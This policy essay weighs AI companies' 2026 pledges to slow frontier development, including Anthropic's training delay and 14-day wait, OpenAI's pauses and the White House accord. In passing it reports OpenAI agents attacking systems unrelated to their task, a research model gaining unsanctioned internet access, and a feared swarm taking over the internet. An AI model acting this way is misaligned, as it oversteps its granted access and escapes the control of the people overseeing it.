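| A limit on computing power replaces "catastrophic risk" | An evaluator can measure it | Better algorithms could produce a more dangerous model within the limit |
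| The limit covers internal use | The company cannot keep training in secret and delay only the release | Outsiders must rely on the evaluator and staff |
| The first two months are unconditional | Nobody has to wait for proof from a rival | The company may lose two months for nothing |
| The continuation names the rivals, the number and the date | The company cannot decide for itself whether measures are "comparable" | Two refusals end the pause, and the Justice Department may object or reply too late |
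| An evaluator publishes a fixed finding | Rivals learn about compliance without seeing trade secrets | "Unable to verify" may leave them guessing |
| Employees have a protected channel | The company cannot easily hide a breach from the evaluator | Staff may still fear for their careers |
| The company pays a deposit | A breach costs money even if customers don't care | A company that values the lead at more than $3 billion may pay |
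| Changes need a board vote and 60 days' notice | Rivals and employees get a warning, and notice given on the first day cannot take effect before the last day of the first stage | A mistaken limit also stays in force for 60 days |

The limit on computing power needs the most care. If researchers learn to train an equally capable model with half the computing power, a company could stay within the limit and still build a model considerably stronger than Model M. The company could promise to lower the limit as its methods improve, but then Evaluator E would have to judge how much they had improved, and the clause would be less simple.

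## Apply the checks to the 2026 promises to slow down

The promises AI leaders made in 2026 were much looser than the invented clause about Model M, and some of the best-known statements were not promises.

In June, Anthropic called for a pause that several countries would join and verify. Amodei's essay of 12 September was milder. It called for pacing, which meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm the result, but not halting training. Amodei wrote the essay because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

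Berkowitz recounts that three rivals replied the same day. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI arm (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct, though the details needed working through. That night David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors.

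On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI. Trump called the accord morally binding.

OpenAI also stopped some of its work twice. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

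| Date in 2026 | Event | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic calls for a verified pause by several countries | Statement of support |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | Act |
| 12 September | Anthropic commits itself to embedded evaluators | Promise; the work had begun by November |
| 12 September | Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorse slower development | Statements of support |
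| By 16 September | Altman says OpenAI will also admit embedded evaluators | Promise |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models | Completed act |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the accord | Promise without dates |
| From November | Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model until January | Act in progress |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research | Promise |
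| 3 December | The accord's signatories set deadlines | Promise with dates |

OpenAI's September pause is a partial exception to Leo Gao's remark that nobody was willing to stop alone. OpenAI, a leading company, stopped for eleven days and still released its GPT-6.2 models about seven weeks later. But it had just found a hole in its own containment, so it had reason to stop whatever its rivals did. The pause is therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI would stop for a danger it had not yet observed.

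The next table applies the earlier checks to the executives' endorsements, the accord and Anthropic's two measures. The judgements are rough.

| Check | Endorsements of 12 September | White House accord | Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | What would change the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Very weak: the executives agreed with a direction and promised no action | Moderate: specific duties to monitor models, but none to slow down | Strong for the delay, which has a minimum length; weaker for the wait, which is an experiment | A limit on training or release that a company's board adopts |
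| Incentive to break | Hardly any, because almost nothing would count as a breach | Low, until an auditor finds a fault that is expensive to fix | Low for now; high once a new model could greatly speed up research | Proof that a company gave up sales or its lead to keep its word |
| Visibility | Poor: nobody knows how fast the companies would otherwise have moved | Good for hiring an auditor, poor for what the auditor finds | Poor for outsiders, better for embedded evaluators | Published findings that the company cannot edit |
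| Clarity of trigger | None | Clear dates, but no level of risk that requires a halt | Clear minimum periods, but Anthropic judges when to resume and which models count | Published tests for resuming and for starting the 14 days |
| Dependence on rivals | High: most of Amodei's plan needs coordination | Low: each company has its own duties | None in the wording | Rivals that match the measures, or exploit them |
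| Likely durability | Short: new models followed within ten weeks | The deadlines will probably hold; any effect on speed is doubtful | The delay will probably last until January; the wait may end when it becomes costly | A missed deadline, an early start, or a wait that survives a close race |

### The endorsements

Whatever the executives did next, they could still claim to have meant their endorsements, like a *Golden Balls* contestant who says "I want us both to go home happy." Anthropic published the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in mid-November. Neither company broke a promise, because neither had said how much it would slow down.

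A company that planned to race would have had good reason to write the same messages. Congressional elections were 51 days away, and Berkowitz reported that legislators were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to act on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders was pressing for a forced pause. A slowdown on the industry's own terms was attractive by comparison. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, added that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was sincere, but also that the proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long run.

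The endorsements did do some harm. Six days later, subscribers sued the companies, alleging that they had made an illegal agreement, and Olson reported that global markets dipped on the Monday after the endorsements. But the executives may not have foreseen either effect, and if they didn't, we can't infer from these harms how much they were willing to sacrifice.

Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public in 2026 looks more like a deliberate sacrifice, but it did not leave the company short of money to compete. Altman said OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company, and staying private did spare it some pressure from shareholders. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. OpenAI also introduced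 a range of products designed to make AI more independent on the day its president signed the accord.

Altman's remark about embedded evaluators is the easiest to check, because evaluators of the kind Amodei described have offices, access badges and company laptops. ABC News reported that Altman called Amodei's idea great and said OpenAI would do the same. A rival deciding how much to trust the September endorsements would learn more from the evaluators' names and terms of access than from another statement about pacing.

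### The accord

Under the accord, each company should set up four layers of oversight. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use. An internal team makes sure the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company fixes the problems they find.

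None of these layers requires a company to pause, slow down or withhold a model. A signatory could monitor its models faithfully and still develop them as fast as it can. The accord is therefore not strictly a pledge of restraint, although it could help outsiders check whether a company is keeping one. Sacks had challenged the companies to slow down, but after the signing he said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei told reporters the accord was only a start.

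The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for their technical controls by 31 December. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the signatories "committed" to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, but will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. On 6 December, Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises were still voluntary and that the auditors had no deadline for finishing.

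The companies will probably meet most of these deadlines. The tasks are less burdensome than a delay in training, journalists will be watching, and only six companies have to comply. In the Seoul case, ten of sixteen companies published their frameworks on time, with less attention from the White House. A reviewer should still check closely what counts as compliance on 1 January. A company can rename an existing safety team to appear compliant, and it can set internal standards that it already meets. If a company keeps its auditor's name secret, the audit belongs under "no evidence".

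It is also difficult to find independent auditors. The companies gave themselves four weeks, and few organisations have the necessary skills. Olson reported that sceptics in the industry objected to METR, which Anthropic had suggested as an evaluator, because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Many safety organisations employ former staff of the leading companies or accept free use of their models. A rival may therefore dismiss a favourable audit even if the auditor was honest.

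The accord could be more useful than its text suggests because the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. In Ostrom's 25-token game, repeated meetings worked better than a single one, but the players used them to agree on how much each would take. The AI companies have no agreed limit on training or release, and competition law makes it risky for them to discuss one.

The government is also watching the companies. Its task force held its first official meeting on 15 October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force's leaders had warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", and one of them is building a system for companies to report hacks and other incidents. They did not discuss new laws or rules. The task force has until 12 February 2027, 120 days from that meeting, to settle how the government should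 handle AI.

This falls well short of the "regulatory gorilla" that backed the nuclear operators' institute, because the task force has not said what would happen to a company that ignored the accord. But its members include Andrew Ferguson, whose Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive the public. If the commission treated a false claim of compliance as deception, breaking the accord could become expensive. The signatories also accepted that laws might eventually follow, so a poor record could lead to regulation that some of them want to avoid.

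### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks does not depend on what its rivals do. It had already begun when Amodei announced it, so he was mainly reporting what the company was doing. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that no security incident prompted the decision and that Amodei was prepared to extend the delay. The company has also paused launches of new models.

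The condition for starting again remains unclear. The passage that StanislavKrym reproduces refers to "a higher standard of alignment and security" but gives no test for it. When pretraining begins in January, outsiders will know that six weeks have passed, but not whether Anthropic met that standard.

They may also wonder whether Anthropic gave anything up by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would now work on the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. This is a fair question because Anthropic had published documentation for its newest model that same month. The Soviet Union proposed a halt to nuclear tests at a similar point.

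Another commenter replied that an employee would expose a sham. That is plausible for an outright lie, which many employees would notice and investors could now sue over. But if the delay merely coincided with a quiet period, Anthropic told the truth and its employees have nothing to expose. An evaluator could settle the matter by comparing the training schedules from before and after the decision.

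Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on news of the delay, to $98.85. Investors may have thought six weeks unimportant or valued the lower risk. They were also reacting to the rest of the essay, and the shares had been volatile since their debut eleven days earlier. Still, the rise suggests that Anthropic can delay briefly without angering its shareholders, which makes the promise easier to keep but less impressive as a sacrifice.

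A different commenter pointed to a more convincing sacrifice, Anthropic's move of a significant number of researchers from improving its models' capabilities to alignment and safety. Those researchers know whether they have changed jobs, and moving them back takes time. Evaluators could count them without revealing any technical secrets.

The 14-day wait has looser wording. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the promise. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will not apply it to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Three points are open to interpretation:

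- Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier.
- The 14 days start after training, so the wording does not clearly stop researchers from using an unfinished version of the model before then.
- Anthropic may use the model for safety research at once, and some of that work may also improve capabilities.

Because all of this happens inside the company, compliance will depend on Anthropic's staff and evaluators. The company also called the wait an experiment, which lets it stop waiting without breaking its promise.

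Anthropic will be more tempted to break the 14-day rule as new models speed up research more. If a new model makes researchers 10 percent more productive, Anthropic loses a little over a day of work by waiting two weeks to use it. If the model triples their output, Anthropic loses the equivalent of four weeks. Early compliance is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would follow the rule when AI could do most of the research.

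Amodei wants the law to require all frontier developers to wait longer, initially 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of that. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more restraint Anthropic would accept if its rivals had to do the same, and suggests that the company sees the race as something like an assurance game. Anthropic may also have chosen a short period to learn how such a wait works in practice.

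Amodei also wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "infeasible and undesirable", but added, almost in passing, that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. This is the most drastic promise of the year and the hardest to test, because it depends on what the company's leaders believe. They would have to change their minds while running a company that investors had just valued at well over $1 trillion.

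### How much time the measures buy

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect of each measure. Lifland wrote it for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. The first relevant milestone is AI that matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates AI research. The second is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Median delay |
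|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| A 14-day wait, kept throughout the period of rapid progress | Automated AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, automated white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days | Automated AI research arrives about 2 months later, automated white-collar work about 3.5 to 5 months later |

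Lifland warned that the figures for the longest wait are highly uncertain. They also rest on the generous assumptions that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The AI Futures Project thought its estimate of 2 to 3 days was slightly too low.

A six-week delay can have such a small effect because Anthropic continued its research. It can still test ideas in smaller experiments and improve its existing models, so the large run starts later but with better methods. Repeating the delay has a larger effect because it interrupts the process by which each model helps build the next.

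Häggström made a simpler calculation. If six more generations of models remain before the point of no return, and nothing improves during the waits, six waits of 14 days delay it by 84 days. That is several times Lifland's estimate. Häggström called the assumptions optimistic and still considered the offer hopelessly inadequate, comparing it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

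Amodei, by contrast, called the six-week delay very substantial because the race is so close. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would use up nearly half of its lead.

Both judgements can be correct if a rival is ready to take Anthropic's place. Anthropic would lose much of its lead, while dangerous capabilities would arrive almost as soon as they would have anyway. But if the AI Futures estimate also applies to Anthropic's own progress, the delay sets the company back only a few days in the race to automate research. A company that intended to race could easily accept that in exchange for a better reputation. The delay might still cost Anthropic sales by making its next product late, but it would be much weaker evidence that the company would give up its lead for safety.

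Besides postponing the release, the delay may also have improved security. If thieves would otherwise have stolen Anthropic's model weights in February, six weeks of security work could matter far more than a three-day delay. Nobody can yet tell whether the work succeeded, so the best evidence would be an outside test of Anthropic's security before and after the delay.

But the measures gain far less time than Amodei thought necessary. In September, he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well. By the AI Futures estimates, the six-week delay and the 14-day wait together add about a month at most. Even the longer wait that Amodei wants Congress to impose would add less than half a year. Lifland saw some value in the 14-day wait as practice, because a company that has tried it will know more about how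 to manage a 90-day wait.

### China and other outsiders

Amodei wrote in the September essay, as quoted by Berkowitz, that if democratic countries slow down by themselves, their pacing "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes". If they slowed down more than that, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead and threaten national security.

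In November, Amodei wrote that US companies were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Slowing down until they had used up that lead would therefore gain them a year at most, the minimum Amodei had hoped for. His figures imply that the United States would need to lengthen its lead or persuade China to slow down too.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Amodei that the United States had other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He also supported three bills that Amodei had recommended for holding China back. Such measures could make a longer slowdown feasible, but they might also make Chinese leaders less willing to cooperate on a slowdown.

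Lifland argued that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any plausible American lead, and so would probably require an international deal. Lifland wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race, the United States should resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. Häggström went further, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

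The commenter who described the transfer of researchers defended Anthropic's decision to continue. Suppose its leaders think AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic is at the front, but only 60 percent if it leaves the race to others. Stopping alone then looks like a bad bet, assuming it would not influence anyone else. But suppose stopping could lead to an international deal that would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 percent. Stopping would then be the better choice if the chance of a deal were above 57 percent. Lifland's proposal relies on the whole country pausing, which would put far more pressure on China than one company could.

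Few people expect a deal soon. Berkowitz found no comparable call for restraint in China, and Olson thought China unlikely to join a voluntary slowdown. Chinese companies make most of the best open models, which many American businesses use because they are cheap. American developers that slowed down could lose more customers to these models, and the businesses that use them might strongly oppose a ban. Microsoft and Amazon also build models but did not sign the White House accord, so its terms do not cover them.

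There has been some movement towards international talks. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In October, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #83* that a new campaign called Team Human is demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

ABC News described the agreements that Amodei thought possible, from easiest to hardest. Governments might first ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They might then agree to test models before release. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder, though Amodei argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast." He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. Inspectors can count missiles, but a speed limit would restrict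 how developers use their models internally, which is hard to check even at an American company that has invited evaluators in.
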